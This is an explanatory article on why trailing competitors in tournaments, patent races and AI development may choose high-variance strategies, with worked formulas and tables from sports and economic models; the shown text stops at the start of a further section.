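# Do trailing competitors take bigger risks? Evidence from tournaments, R&D races and AI development

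## What is variance-seeking by a trailing competitor?

Variance-seeking means choosing an option with a wide spread of possible outcomes over one with a narrow spread, even when the wide option does worse on average. Economists and sports analysts have long argued that it suits a competitor who is behind in a contest (the laggard) but not the one in front (the leader).

The usual illustration comes from American football. A team that trails in the last minutes and has to reach the end zone can run with the ball, which gains a little ground almost every time, or throw it as far as possible towards a crowd of players near the goal line, a play known as a Hail Mary. *Scoring Strategies for the Underdog* (Skinner, 2011) compares these two plays and a short pass using made-up numbers. A run gains 3 yards nine times in ten, a short pass gains 10 yards one time in four, and a Hail Mary gains 50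 yards one time in fifty. The average gain is therefore 2.7 yards for the run, 2.5 for the short pass and 1 for the Hail Mary, so a coach trying to maximise average yardage would never choose the Hail Mary. But if the team has 40 yards to cover and one play left, only the Hail Mary can win the game, and it does so 2% of the time.

When more plays remain, the best choice depends on the size of the deficit. By Skinner's approximate rule, the team should run while it needs fewer than 2.8 yards per remaining play, throw short passes while it needs between 2.8 and 4.9, and throw Hail Marys above that. The upper threshold is rough because the rule assumes many plays, whereas one long pass usually decides the outcome. The available plays and their odds are the same in all these cases, so the best choice changes only because the distance to be made up does.

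The general claim is that in a contest that rewards finishing position, a competitor who is far enough behind can raise its chance of winning by widening the spread of its results, even if this somewhat lowers its average result. The leader benefits from narrowing the spread to protect its position. The claim assumes that a high-variance option exists, that falling even further behind does the laggard little harm, and that ordinary play will probably not close the gap. It concerns which strategy is advantageous, and the evidence on whether real competitors choose that strategy is much less clear.

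### Averages, spreads and prizes

The mean of a gamble is its average result over many repetitions. The variance measures how widely the results scatter, and is the average squared distance from the mean. Two gambles can have the same mean but very different variances. Skinner's example is a basketball team that makes half of its two-point shots and a third of its three-point shots. Both kinds of shot average one point, but three-pointers have twice the variance, so the team should prefer them when it expects to lose and avoid them when it is the favourite. More realistically, the team might make only 30% of its three-pointers. Switching to them then lowers its expected score by 10% and raises the variance by 90%, and whether that helps the team depends on the deficit and the time left.

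"Risk" in this literature nearly always means variance, which is different from the chance of losing. In ice hockey, a losing team may replace its goalkeeper with an extra attacker. Asness and Brown (2018), in *Pulling the Goalie*, estimated from the 2015–16 National Hockey League season that the switch about triples the team's chance of scoring in any ten seconds, from 0.65% to 1.97%, and multiplies the opponent's chance more than six times, to 4.30%. The switch therefore greatly worsens the team's expected goal difference, but losing by two goals is usually no worse in the league table than losing by one. In their model, a team one goal down should make the switch with 6 minutes and 10 seconds left. The switch makes the score more volatile but defeat less likely, which is why Asness and Brown describe it as insurance.

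Economists call a contest that rewards competitors by rank a rank-order tournament. Lazear and Rosen began the study of these contests in 1981 with *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, which analyzed firms that pay workers by rank rather than output. Many other activities have a partly similar structure. Genakos and Pagliero (2012), in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, mention mutual funds competing for investors' money, companies competing for patents, pupils ranked by their schools, and most sporting events.

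The extreme form is the winner-take-all prize, where second place earns nothing. Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, use it as a simplified picture of how markets reward research. They think an inferior invention earns something, but disproportionately little, and that in pure science the prize is the credit for being first.

A research and development (R&D) race is a contest of this kind in which firms spend money over time to reach or hold a technological lead. In a patent race, the finishing line is a patentable discovery. It is harder to see who is behind in an R&D race than on a scoreboard. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues define the laggard as the firm with the longer expected time until discovery if both firms spend the same. The distance between the two firms is the gap.

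### Four responses to falling behind

A trailing competitor can work harder, take more risk, cut safety work or give up. People who call competitors "desperate" tend not to distinguish these responses, but variance-seeking refers only to taking more risk.

The difference between effort and risk is easiest to see in a formula. In the model of Jacober and Santos-Pinto (2025), in *Less Risk, More Effort*, a player's output is

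Q = t + a + ε

where t is ability, a is effort and ε is luck, which averages zero. Working harder raises a, at a cost, and so shifts the whole range of possible results upwards. Taking more risk raises the variance of ε and leaves the average where it was. The two choices affect each other, because the more luck decides the outcome, the less it pays to work. Jacober and Santos-Pinto cite a 2002 result by the economist Hans Hvide: when players choose both, a tournament can collapse into maximum risk and minimal effort.

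Being behind does not reliably make a competitor work harder. In the two-stage patent race modeled in *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987), the leader does more R&D than the follower, and both increase their efforts if the follower draws level. Kassab and Xie (2025) ran patent races in the laboratory and found the same ordering, with effort highest among tied players, lower among leaders and lowest among followers. A trailing competitor may spend less while taking bigger risks, so a small budget is poor evidence that it is avoiding risk.

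It is rational for a trailing competitor to give up when it has no way to take the lead. In the model of Fudenberg and colleagues, even a follower that is only slightly behind leaves the race if the leader can make sure of staying ahead until the end. It keeps competing if it has a chance of "leapfrogging", which means jumping ahead and becoming the favourite. A high-variance project can offer that chance, so a trailing competitor may gamble instead of quitting.

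People most often confuse variance-seeking with another response to being behind, cutting safety work. Suppose an AI developer is a year behind and has enough computing power for one large training run. If it follows its rivals' recipe, it will almost certainly get a model somewhat worse than the leader's. Trying a training method that nobody has tested at that scale would be variance-seeking, because it will probably waste the run but might produce the best model in the world.

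Now suppose the same developer has trained its model by the standard recipe, but skips six weeks of tests of whether the model will deceive its operators or help a user make a weapon. The model almost certainly comes out six weeks sooner. This corner-cutting raises the developer's average speed but hardly changes the spread of places in which it might finish.

Skipping a test is also a gamble, but it offers a small, nearly certain gain with a small chance of disaster. An untested method will probably bring a loss but has a small chance of a large success, which makes it more useful to a developer who is far behind. The six weeks saved by skipping a test will not close a one-year gap, though they might well decide a race between two developers who are almost level. The temptation to skip tests could therefore be strongest in a close race, and the temptation to gamble on methods strongest in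 a lopsided one, so evidence about one is not automatically evidence about the other.

The cases also differ in who bears the losses. If the training run fails, the developer and its investors lose their money, which is a private risk. An untested model is a shared risk because it can also harm rivals and bystanders. A gamble on capability can also put other people at risk, because a novel training method may produce a model that existing safety tests were not designed for.

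### Strategy and temperament

None of the reasoning so far requires anyone to enjoy risk. Economists call a player risk-neutral if it values a gamble at its average payoff, so it values a coin toss for $100 the same as $50 in hand. A risk-neutral coach still throws the Hail Mary, because the payoff is the win and the Hail Mary offers the best chance of winning. The prize structure produces this strategic risk-taking. Asness and Brown compare it to holding a stock option that is close to expiring and currently worthless to exercise. The investor should want the share price to swing more widely, since a large rise would make the option valuable and a fall would add no further loss.

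People who are behind may also gamble for psychological reasons. In prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and tend to avoid risk when facing gains and seek it when facing losses. In one of their experiments, 92% of participants chose an 80% chance of losing 4,000 over a certain loss of 3,000, even though the gamble was worse on average. When the same sums were gains, 80% took the certain 3,000. A laggard who treats the leader's position as the reference point sees being behind as a loss, and so may gamble rather than accept defeat. The strategic and psychological accounts often predict the same behaviour, but only the psychological motive remains when rewards depend solely on absolute performance.

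A decision-maker's temperament can also work against the incentive to take risks. In *The Risk of Caution*, Carson, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2020) asked master's students in a programme on business and technology to decide which hypothetical research projects to fund, and paid them in a way that favoured the riskier ones. Most still chose the safer projects, and those with more personal tolerance for risk were more likely to back a potential breakthrough. Students' choices among hypothetical projects may not carry over to a company's research board. Still, the result is a reason not to infer behaviour from incentives alone, because a trailing company may have strong strategic reasons to gamble but a cautious manager who declines to do so.

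### A short history of the idea

The first formal treatment of risk-taking by trailing competitors in economics seems to be an unpublished paper by Stephen Bronars, which later writers date to 1986 or 1987. Jacober and Santos-Pinto credit Bronars as the first to analyse tournaments in which players choose their risk. In that model, the players move in sequence, and the trailing player tends towards a high-risk strategy while the leader prefers a low-risk one.

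Work on patent races asked whether a winner-take-all prize makes research riskier than society would want. de Meza and Klette (1986), in *Is the market biased against risky R&D?*, contradicted an earlier analysis by Dasgupta and Stiglitz and showed that, when invention times follow a symmetric distribution, competing firms may choose riskier research than is socially best but never safer. Bhattacharya and Mookherjee (1986), in *Portfolio Choice in Research and Development*, found that the gap between firms' choices and the social optimum depends on skewness, meaning how lopsided the distribution of results is. Dasgupta and Maskin also concluded that competition encourages excessive risk, arguing that each firm wants to make the discovery itself even though society benefits whoever makes it.

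The firms in Dasgupta and Maskin's model are identical and risk-neutral, and neither is behind. The extra risk comes from the prize alone. Many risky projects in a field therefore do not show that trailing competitors gamble. Showing that requires evidence that they take more risk than leaders do.

Park (1987), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices*, added competitors' positions to the analysis with a two-stage race in which the leader invests more and the follower is more likely to choose the riskier of two paths that require the same effort on average. Cabral (2003), in *R&D Competition when firms Choose Variance*, gave conditions under which, in a race with no fixed end, the leader chooses the safe technology and the trailing firm chooses the risky one.

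By then the idea had reached finance, where annual rankings of mutual funds create a tournament. Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996), in *Of Tournaments and Temptations*, reported that funds doing badly at mid-year then raised their volatility more than funds doing well. The theory behind such findings is still disputed. *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments* (2024) argues that with more than two funds, the leader should be the one making strategic moves. Risk is also hard to measure. Most studies infer it from the spread of results, which reflects both what competitors attempted and how well they carried it out. Genakos and Pagliero avoided this problem by studying weightlifters, who have to announce the weight before they try to lift it.

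### Why it matters for AI

A developer with a long lead has time to test its systems before releasing them, but rivals far behind it can still matter. If laggards gamble, the lead gives them a reason to try methods they would have rejected in a closer race. Suppose five laggards each try a different method with a one-in-ten chance of overtaking the leader. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is about 41%. The new leader would then hold a powerful system built by a method it had barely tried, with rivals close enough to discourage a pause.

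So a large lead does not by itself make rivals harmless, though it may if, for example, distant laggards quit or are content to copy the leader a year late. The outcome depends largely on how closely the AI industry resembles a winner-take-all contest. Unlike the hockey team a goal down with a minute left, a third-place developer with paying customers has something to lose if it wastes its one big training run.

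## Why does a tournament reward the laggard for taking risk?

In Skinner's football example, the distance to the goal line was fixed. In most contests, the result needed to win varies because the rival's result is also uncertain. The same reasoning still applies, and one formula can express it for two players.

### Two players

Suppose two players compete for one prize, and each player's score follows a normal distribution, the symmetric bell curve. The leader's average score is higher by d points, which is the gap. The leader's score has standard deviation σ₁ and the laggard's σ₂ (the standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so it is in points). If the scores are independent, the difference between them also follows a bell curve, with average d and standard deviation

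s = √(σ₁² + σ₂²)

The laggard wins when luck more than wipes out the gap, which happens with probability

P(laggard wins) = Φ(−d / s)

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a normal variable with average 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below x. Both players' risk choices affect the laggard's chance of winning only through s. A larger s brings d/s closer to zero and that chance closer to one half.

If the gap is 10 points and each player has a standard deviation of 5, s is about 7.1 and the laggard wins 7.9% of the time. Switching to a method with the same average but a standard deviation of 20 raises s to 20.6 and the laggard's chance of winning to 31%. If the risky method is also 5 points worse on average, the gap grows to 15, but the laggard still wins 23% of the time, about three times as often as with the original method.

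The gamble stops improving the laggard's chance of winning only when the larger gap, divided by the larger s, equals the original ratio of 1.41. That happens at a gap of about 29, so the laggard would give up about 19 points of average performance before it preferred the safe method. In general, the most a laggard would give up is d × (new s / old s − 1), which is proportional to the gap. A laggard 1 point behind would give up at most 1.9 points for the same increase in risk, and a player who is level would give up nothing.

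The leader wins whenever the laggard does not, so it wants s to be as small as possible. When both standard deviations are 5, the leader wins 92.1% of the time, and cutting its own standard deviation to zero raises this to 97.7%. Once the laggard has raised its standard deviation to 20, the same cut raises the leader's chance of winning only from 68.6% to 69.1%. The variances add, so when the laggard's is much larger, the leader can barely reduce s by cutting its own.

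Kräkel and Sliwka (2001) point out in *Risk Taking in Asymmetric Tournaments* that it makes no difference in this model whether the gap comes from a head start or from greater ability. *Strategic Choice of Variability in Multiround Contests and Contests with Handicaps* reaches a similar conclusion for a wider set of contests. Competitors should maximise variability in a weak position and minimise it in a strong one, though intermediate levels are sometimes best.

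Risk helps the laggard because the curve relating a player's score to its chance of winning is convex below the leader's average, meaning that it gets steeper as the score rises. In the example, if the leader's standard deviation is 5, a laggard that finishes exactly 10 points below the leader's average wins 2.3% of the time. Five points of good luck raise that to 15.9%, a gain of 13.6 percentage points, while five points of bad luck lower it to 0.1%, a loss of only 2.2 percentage points. A symmetric gamble therefore raises the laggard's chance of winning on average. Above the leader's average, the curve flattens as the score rises, so a similar gamble reduces a player's chance of winning.

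### Three players

In *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments*, Joseph Chen, Eric Hughson and Neal Stoughton model equally able fund managers who compete over two periods for a single prize. In each period, a manager can choose any standard deviation of returns from zero up to a cap without lowering the average return. With two managers, the one ahead after the first period always cuts its risk to zero, however small the lead, and the one behind always takes the maximum. With a third manager, a small lead is no longer a reason to be cautious.

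With three managers, the leader has to beat the better of two rivals. The higher of two random scores is usually above either rival's average, so a leader slightly ahead of each rival is probably still behind whichever does better. Like a laggard, the leader is then on the steep part of the curve and gains from variance.

The table applies the model to a leader whose two rivals are tied and both take the maximum risk. The lead is in units of the maximum standard deviation.

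| Lead | Leader's chance if it locks in | Leader's chance if it takes full risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0% | 33.3% |
| 0.5 | 47.8% | 48.3% |
| 1 | 70.8% | 63.4% |
| 1.5 | 87.1% | 76.6% |
| 2 | 95.5% | 86.6% |
| 3 | 99.7% | 96.9% |

A player with no lead who locks in wins only if both rivals have below-average luck, which happens one time in four. If that player takes full risk instead, all three players are identical and each wins one time in three. The leader should switch to locking in once its lead is just over half a standard deviation. Chen and colleagues prove that the lead at which to switch is at least the most likely value of the better rival's score and at most the median of that score.

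In this model, all three managers take maximum risk in the first period, because only the manager who comes out ahead gains the option to lock in the lead. That option is worth most at a moderate lead, about ten percentage points in the table, and little at a very large one, since the leader will probably win anyway. After the first period, the leader reduces risk if the lead is large enough, while the two trailing managers keep taking maximum risk whatever its size.

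If laggards take more risk than leaders late in a contest, the laggards may have raised their risk or the leaders may have cut theirs. Chen and colleagues argue that leaders' cuts explain the pattern in mutual funds. But their theoretical result depends on players being able to take more risk without lowering their average performance. If a riskier method lowers the average, as in the two-player example, the amount of variance worth accepting grows with the gap, so a player that falls further behind has a reason to change its method.

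More rivals strengthen the incentive to take risks. If nine rivals are level with each other and all take full risk, a leader half a standard deviation ahead of them would win less than 4% of the time by locking in that lead. Even a player with no lead would win 10% of the time by taking full risk. Fang and Noe (2018), in *Less competition, more meritocracy?*, also find that more competitive contests lead to more risk-taking, and that the winner is then less likely to be the ablest contestant because luck matters more.

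### When players also choose how hard to work

The calculations so far hold effort fixed. If players also choose how hard to work, they can end up taking maximum risk and making minimal effort, an outcome Hvide described in *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking* (2002). When the players are equal, extra risk lets both work less while each still has a one-half chance of winning. Each gains from raising its own risk whatever the other does, so they don't need to agree to it.

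Kräkel and Sliwka add a gap to this set-up, in a paper that appeared in a journal in 2004. Two players choose low or high risk, observe each other's choice, and then choose their effort. In equilibrium both exert the same effort,

e = (w / c) × φ(d / s) / s

where w is the difference between the winner's and loser's prizes, c measures how costly effort is, and φ is the height of the standard bell curve. The equal efforts cancel out, so the chances of winning are the same as before, but both players bear the cost.

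Effort is highest when s equals the gap. Neither player has much reason to work if luck is small compared with the gap, because the result is nearly settled, or if luck is much larger than the gap, because work rarely changes the result. In the example with a gap of 10, raising s from 7.1 to 10 increases effort by about 17%, while raising it to 20.6 leaves effort about 17% below its level at 7.1.

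The players therefore compete over who wins but share an interest in keeping effort down. When the prize is small relative to the cost of effort, the chance of winning matters more to them, so the leader plays safe and the laggard gambles, as in the usual result. When the prize is large, both would work hard, so saving effort matters more and close rivals may both gamble. Suppose the leader is ahead by 1 and both players have a standard deviation of 20. If the leader cuts its standard deviation to 5, its chance of winning rises only from 51.4% to 51.9%, so a modest saving in effort is enough to keep it gambling.

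Kräkel and Sliwka also find that with a large gap and a large prize both players may play safe, because a gamble by the laggard would revive the contest and make both work harder. This exception to the rule that laggards gamble is doubtful. Suppose the gap is 30, the leader plays safe, and the available standard deviations are again 5 and 20. The laggard has a 7% chance of winning if it gambles and practically none otherwise. It would refuse the gamble only if the work that followed at least cancelled out the value of that 7% chance. But then it would do better to gamble and not work at all than to play safe or to gamble and work. Both playing safe is therefore not an equilibrium, at least with these numbers.

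The clear separation between the two motives also depends on both players working equally hard. Kräkel (2008), in *Optimal risk taking in an uneven tournament game with risk averse players*, studies contests where their efforts differ and derives conditions under which the favourite raises its chance of winning by taking more risk and the underdog by taking less.

Hvide's pessimistic result depends on what kinds of gamble are available. *Choosing Your Own Luck* (Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin, 2025) models identical players who can add any noise to their effort, as long as the noise averages zero and no result falls below zero. A player who wants frequent high results therefore needs a high average, which takes effort. For a wide range of effort costs, giving the winner the whole prize produces the most effort, so a winner-take-all prize can encourage both hard work and gambling.

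Players may also be wrong about who is ahead. Jacober and Santos-Pinto model two equally able players who both overestimate their own ability, so each believes it is the leader. If the imagined lead is small, both still take high risk to save effort. If it is large, both play safe to protect it. In their numerical example, players choose between standard deviations of 2 and 4, and both choose the lower one once each imagines a lead of about 0.96. They then work harder than players with accurate beliefs would, because effort has more effect on who wins when luck plays a smaller part. Once the imagined lead exceeds about 3.3, they grow complacent and work less.

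Jacober and Santos-Pinto find that when only one of two equally able players is overconfident, that player may take less risk than its rational rival but never more. By the same logic, a laggard that believes it is ahead may play safe to protect a lead it does not have. In a related 2025 paper that covers only effort, Santos-Pinto and Petros Sekeris find that a player works harder than its rival only at intermediate levels of confidence. These results concern people who overrate their ability, so they don't rule out that someone who underrates the danger of a project could take too much risk.

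### What the result assumes

The basic result assumes that outcomes are symmetric, risk has a cap, finishing last is no worse than losing any other way, and everyone knows how large the gap is.

Symmetry matters because two gambles with the same average and variance can give very different chances of winning. Suppose the leader is certain to score just under 50 and the laggard averages 40. If the laggard has an even chance of scoring 20 or 60, it wins half the time. If it instead has an 80% chance of scoring 50 and a 20% chance of scoring zero, the average is still 40 and the standard deviation is still 20, but it wins 80% of the time.

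Taking the least risk isn't the leader's best choice here either, because the laggard can aim just above a fixed score. Suppose instead that the leader spreads its score evenly between 0 and 100. It still averages 50, but a laggard that averages 40 and cannot score below zero now wins at most 40% of the time, whatever gamble it chooses.

*Winning ways* (Fang, Ke and colleagues, 2024) analyses equally able contestants who can choose any pattern of results with a given average and no score below zero. None chooses the minimum or maximum risk. Among contests of a given size, a winner-take-all prize produces the widest spread of results, with many poor performances and a few excellent ones. A contest that singles out only the worst performer produces mostly good results and a few very bad ones. Earlier models, which allowed only symmetric gambles, predicted maximum risk when fewer than half the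 contestants win a prize and no risk when more than half do. When contestants can choose any gamble, their results instead follow the first lopsided pattern if fewer than half win and the second if more than half do.

The cap on risk determines how much a lead is worth. If two players could take unlimited symmetric risk, the laggard could bring its chance of winning as close to one half as it liked, whatever the gap, and being ahead would bring no benefit. A low cap preserves most of the leader's advantage. With a gap of 10 and a leader whose standard deviation is 5, a laggard that can raise its own only from 5 to 6 improves its chance from 7.9% to 10%. A laggard in that position may be willing to gamble but have no gamble available that would help much.

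A penalty for finishing last can discourage risk in a contest between three level players. A player that plays safe against two rivals taking full risk comes first a quarter of the time and last a quarter of the time. Taking full risk raises both figures to a third. If the penalty equals the prize, the player has no reason to prefer either choice, and if the penalty is larger, it should play safe. In a two-player contest with fixed effort, the penalty has no effect on risk-taking because the loser is always last. Gilpatric (2009), in *Risk Taking in Contests and the Role of Carrots and Sticks*, finds that an organiser can use a penalty for finishing last to eliminate wasteful risk-taking. Fang and colleagues show that moving money from the top prize to the worst performer can encourage risk.

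A penalty for finishing last does not deter a player who is already likely to finish last. Suppose a laggard is one standard deviation behind two rivals that are tied and taking the maximum risk. Raising its risk from zero to the maximum increases its chance of coming first from 2.5% to 11.3% and lowers its chance of coming last from 70.8% to 63.4%. A penalty would restrain this player only if it depended on absolute performance rather than rank, as bankruptcy does.

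When outsiders cannot observe who is ahead, players may choose their risk to influence what others believe. Degeorge, Moselle and Zeckhauser (2004), in *The Ecology of Risk Taking*, model firms whose owners will soon sell them to investors who see only the latest earnings. In their example, half the firms are good and earn 3 if they play safe. The other half are bad and earn 2 if they play safe. Gambling would raise a good firm's average earnings to 3.02 and lower a bad firm's to 1.98. Yet the bad firms gamble and the good ones play safe. A gamble gives a bad firm a 19% chance of earning 3, and investors who see earnings of 3 think the firm is 84% likely to be good.

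If only a tenth of the firms are good, investors are more suspicious of a decent result, and the good firms gamble too in the hope of an outstanding one. Outsiders therefore cannot always infer from a gamble that a firm is weak. *Skewing the odds* finds that some weak players choose safer strategies when contestants do not know one another's strength.

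## When does a laggard gamble in a long R&D race, and when does it quit?

A football team in the last minute of a match needs to think only about the final score, while an R&D race can last for years with no fixed end. A laggard whose gamble fails is still in the race but further behind, and has to decide whether to gamble again, carry on steadily or stop paying for research that may never win anything.

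In Park's model of a two-stage race, the follower is more likely to choose a riskier path than a safer one that needs the same effort on average. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose the leader will finish in 12 months and the follower's reliable path takes 18, so the follower is certain to lose. A path with an even chance of taking 9 or 27 months also averages 18, but it would let the follower win half the time. Against a follower who takes 18 months, the leader is certain to win by finishing in 12, but would lose half the time if it switched to a path with an even chance of taking 3 or 21 months.

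Park also finds that firms compete harder in the second stage than in the first. But in a race with only two stages, a failed gamble can have little effect on later choices, and those choices distinguish a long race from a single contest.

### Firms that choose only the spread

Cabral's 2003 model has no finish line. Two firms move forward for an unlimited number of periods and choose between a low-variance and a high-variance technology. According to NYU Stern's *Recent research* page, the paper began as half of a draft called *Football, Sailing, and R&D*, and the other half dealt with whether a laggard should use the same method as the leader.

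In *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?*, Cabral and Anderson (2004; journal version 2007) model the race in continuous time. The two firms influence how widely the gap between them swings but not its average direction. At every moment, each firm earns a payoff that rises with its lead but stays within fixed limits. The firms earn these payoffs even if nobody wins the race, so the model suits an industry in which the better product earns more every year.

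Economists usually solve such games by looking for a Markov perfect equilibrium, in which each firm's strategy depends only on the current state, here the gap, and is the best reply to the other's from every possible gap. The value function, V(x), gives the expected discounted payoff of a firm whose lead is x, with x negative for a laggard.

The shape of this function determines who gambles. Let u(x) be what the firm earns per year at that gap, r the yearly discount rate, and v the variance that the two firms' choices together add to the gap each year. Then

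rV(x) = u(x) + ½ v V″(x)

The left side is the yearly return that an investor would require on an asset worth V. The right side is the return that the firm provides, which consists of its current earnings and the expected change in its value as the gap moves at random. V″ is the curvature of the value function. When it is positive, the function is convex, so random movement raises the firm's value on average. Rearranging the equation gives

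V″(x) = 2 [rV(x) − u(x)] / v

Because v is positive, the curvature has the same sign as rV − u, which is the firm's value, expressed as a yearly income, minus what it earns now. A firm therefore gains from variance if it will earn more on average in the future than it does now.

A laggard far behind already earns close to the minimum, so it has little left to lose and much to gain. This makes rV greater than u, and the laggard chooses the high-variance method. A leader far ahead earns close to the maximum and has more to lose than to gain, so it chooses the low-variance method. Neither choice requires a deadline to be near.

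Cabral and Anderson prove this for patient firms that are sufficiently far ahead or behind. Patience matters because an impatient firm gives most weight to what happens next. Suppose a distant laggard would lose its last large customer if it slipped a little further, and gain almost nothing if it moved up a little. If impatient enough, it will protect that customer and ignore the small chance of one day leading the industry.

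### Close races

Cabral and Anderson also give a condition under which both firms gamble when neither is far ahead. By the equation above, they do so only if each expects to earn more in the future, on average, than it does now. This can happen if the two firms together earn more when one is far ahead than when they are level.

For two equally able and very patient firms, rV is close to the midpoint between what a firm earns far ahead and what it earns far behind, because each can expect to lead about half the time over a long enough race. Suppose a firm earns 10 when far ahead and nothing when far behind, so the midpoint is 5. If level firms fight a price war and earn nothing, both gamble while the race is close, and the leader switches to the safe method only once it earns more than 5.

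Now suppose that firms that are level earn 6 each because customers are willing to pay for both products. Both then play safe in a close race. A firm that falls slightly behind but still earns 5.5 also plays safe, and it starts to gamble only when its income drops below 5. So a trailing firm that still earns enough may not gamble until it is fairly far behind.

If the two firms always divide the same total, they can't both gain from variance at the same gap. Their current earnings add up to that total, and so do their values when expressed as yearly incomes. If one firm's value, in those terms, is above its current earnings, the other's must be below by the same amount. This applies to a two-player contest for a single fixed prize, so close rivals in such a contest both gamble only if they have another reason to, such as saving effort.

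When both firms gamble in a close race, one quickly becomes dominant. The gap changes fastest while the firms are nearly level and slows down once the leader has switched to the safe method. Much of an early lead may therefore be due to luck, yet the lead can still last a long time.

### A race that costs money

When firms choose only the variance, a laggard never quits because staying in costs it nothing. Yet quitting is central to the older literature on patent races. If research costs money and progress is certain, the slightest lead can make the other firm quit at once, a result known as ε-preemption. Fudenberg and colleagues showed that if research consists of several uncertain steps, or if firms cannot see what their rivals are currently doing, firms can compete hard while they are nearly even, and the laggard drops out only when it is far behind.

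Liu (2023), in *Hail Mary Pass*, combines the choice of risk with the choice to quit. Two firms compete for a single prize, P. The safe method moves a firm forward by exactly 1 unit a year, while the risky method moves it forward by 1 + π units a year on average, with a standard deviation of σ. Over a short interval dt, a firm's progress k changes by

dk = (1 + aπ) dt + aσ dw

where a is 0 for the safe method and 1 for the risky one, and dw is random noise that averages zero. If π is negative, the risky method is slower on average.

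Whoever is ahead makes the winning discovery at rate λ. If λ is 0.2 a year, the average wait is five years. The follower must take the lead before it can win. Each firm pays a running cost of c a year until the race ends or it quits, and a firm that quits cannot return.

A follower that stays in this race always uses the risky method, no matter how low that method's average return is. If the follower played safe, the leader could do the same, and the gap would never change. The follower would then pay c every year with no chance of winning, so it would do better to quit.

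But the follower quits if it falls too far behind. At some gap, k*, called the drop-out boundary, its chance of catching up before the leader succeeds no longer justifies the running cost.

What the leader does depends on how good the risky method is. The leader uses it when

πV′ + ½σ²V″ > 0

where V′ is the value of a little more progress. The first term is the benefit of any extra average progress. The second is the effect of variance, which is negative because the leader's value function is concave as long as the follower is still in the race.

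If π is zero or negative, the risky method has what Liu calls a low return. The leader has no reason to use it, so only the follower gambles. If the return is high enough, both firms use the risky method at every gap because it is simply a good investment. The dividing line for a high return is

π/σ = ½ √(r + λ) × f(φ)

Here φ = λP/c compares the prize that the leader can expect to win per year with the yearly cost of competing. Liu calls it the profitability of the contest, and it must be above 1 for even the leader to take part. The function f rises from 0 to 1 as φ grows:

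f(φ) = √(2φ(√(φ² + 8) + φ) − 8) / (√(φ² + 8) + φ)

With r = 0.05, λ = 0.2 and φ = 4, f is about 0.89 and ½√(r + λ) is 0.25, so the line is at about 0.22.

When the risky method has a medium return, between zero and this line, a leader with a small lead plays safe but starts to gamble when the follower is close to quitting. At that point the leader's value is almost what it would be without a rival. The curvature of its value function approaches zero, so variance hardly hurts it and even a small positive return is enough to justify the risk. A lucky result would drive the follower out, and the leader would still be well ahead after an unlucky one.

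The table gives the solution of Liu's equations for these values of r, λ and φ. Gaps are in multiples of σ, the standard deviation of the risky method's progress over one year.

| Extra return of the risky method (π/σ) | Who gambles | Gap at which the laggard quits (k*/σ) |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | Laggard only | 1.32 |
| −0.5 | Laggard only | 1.61 |
| 0 | Laggard only | 2.03 |
| 0.1 | Laggard, and the leader once the gap passes 1.61 | 2.46 |
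| 0.23 or more | Both, at every gap | 2.88 |

If σ is 1, a typical year's swing is as large as a year of safe progress, and the risky method in the top row makes no progress on average. The laggard still uses this method at any gap up to 1.32 years of safe progress, and quits if it falls further behind.

The lower rows show why a laggard's use of a new method is weak evidence of gambling when leaders adopt it too. The method may just be good, or the leaders may be trying to drive their rivals out of the race. A laggard's use of a method with a worse average result than the standard one is much stronger evidence, because in this model a leader would never choose it.

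Liu shows that this equilibrium is the only one that satisfies the standard equations for such games, but leaves open whether there are others that don't satisfy them. The model also assumes that a failed gamble harms only the firm that takes it, whereas some models of AI races include a disaster that harms everyone.

### What moves the drop-out boundary

A larger prize keeps a laggard in the race longer. If the risky and safe methods are equally good on average, doubling the prize in the example moves the boundary from 2.03 to 2.96, and halving the prize moves it to 1.18. Only the ratio of the prize to the running cost matters here, so halving the cost has the same effect as doubling the prize.

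The gap at which a laggard quits also depends on how risky the available methods are. If the average return stays the same, doubling a method's spread doubles that gap. With no spread at all, the laggard quits as soon as it falls behind. In Liu's basic model, a laggard stays in the race only because it might get lucky and catch up.

A laggard is most persistent when discoveries come at an intermediate speed. Faster discovery makes the race more attractive by bringing the prize closer, but it also gives the laggard less time to catch up. If the prize is worth 20 years of running costs, the boundary is 1.52 when the average wait for a discovery is ten years, 2.20 when it is two years and 1.82 when it is six months.

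A laggard also gives up sooner when its rival is more persistent, because taking the lead is worth less if it doesn't end the competition. In the example with equal average returns, the laggard holds on until the gap reaches 2.92 if its rival would quit the moment it lost the lead, but gives up at 1.96 if the rival would never quit.

A prize for second place can move the boundary in either direction. Liu extends the model so that the loser also receives something, provided it stays until the end. When the follower still has no chance of winning from behind, the profitability of the contest becomes

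φ = λ(P₁ − P₂) / (c − λP₂)

where P₁ and P₂ are the first and second prizes. A second prize narrows the difference between winning and losing, which makes catching up less valuable, but it also pays part of the laggard's costs.

Suppose λ is 0.2 and the running cost is 1 a year. If the winner gets the whole prize fund of 8, φ is 1.6. Moving 1 unit to the loser reduces φ to 1.5, so the laggard quits sooner. If the fund is 20, moving 2 units to the loser increases φ from 4 to 5.3, so the laggard stays longer. Once the second prize exceeds 5, it covers the running costs the laggard expects to pay before the race ends, so the laggard never quits.

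Liu finds that a winner-take-all prize is best for an organiser who wants the discovery as soon as possible only when the prize fund is small. With a larger fund, an almost equal split keeps both firms in the race. This speeds up the discovery in a version of the model where the follower can also make it, though at a lower rate than the leader.

In Liu's model, the laggard still gambles when there is a second prize that depends only on finishing second. It receives the same amount whether it is one year behind or five, so it has nothing to lose except its place in the race. The result would change if customers would pay for a product slightly worse than the best but not for one years out of date. A failed gamble would then reduce the laggard's income, and by Cabral and Anderson's reasoning it might play safe until most of that income was gone.

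### Cheap long shots and catching up by work

In Liu's model, the laggard must either pay the full running cost or leave. A real firm can also cut its research budget or look for a cheaper line of research. *Two Ways to the Top* (Andrews 2016) models two firms that choose how much to spend and which of two kinds of method to use.

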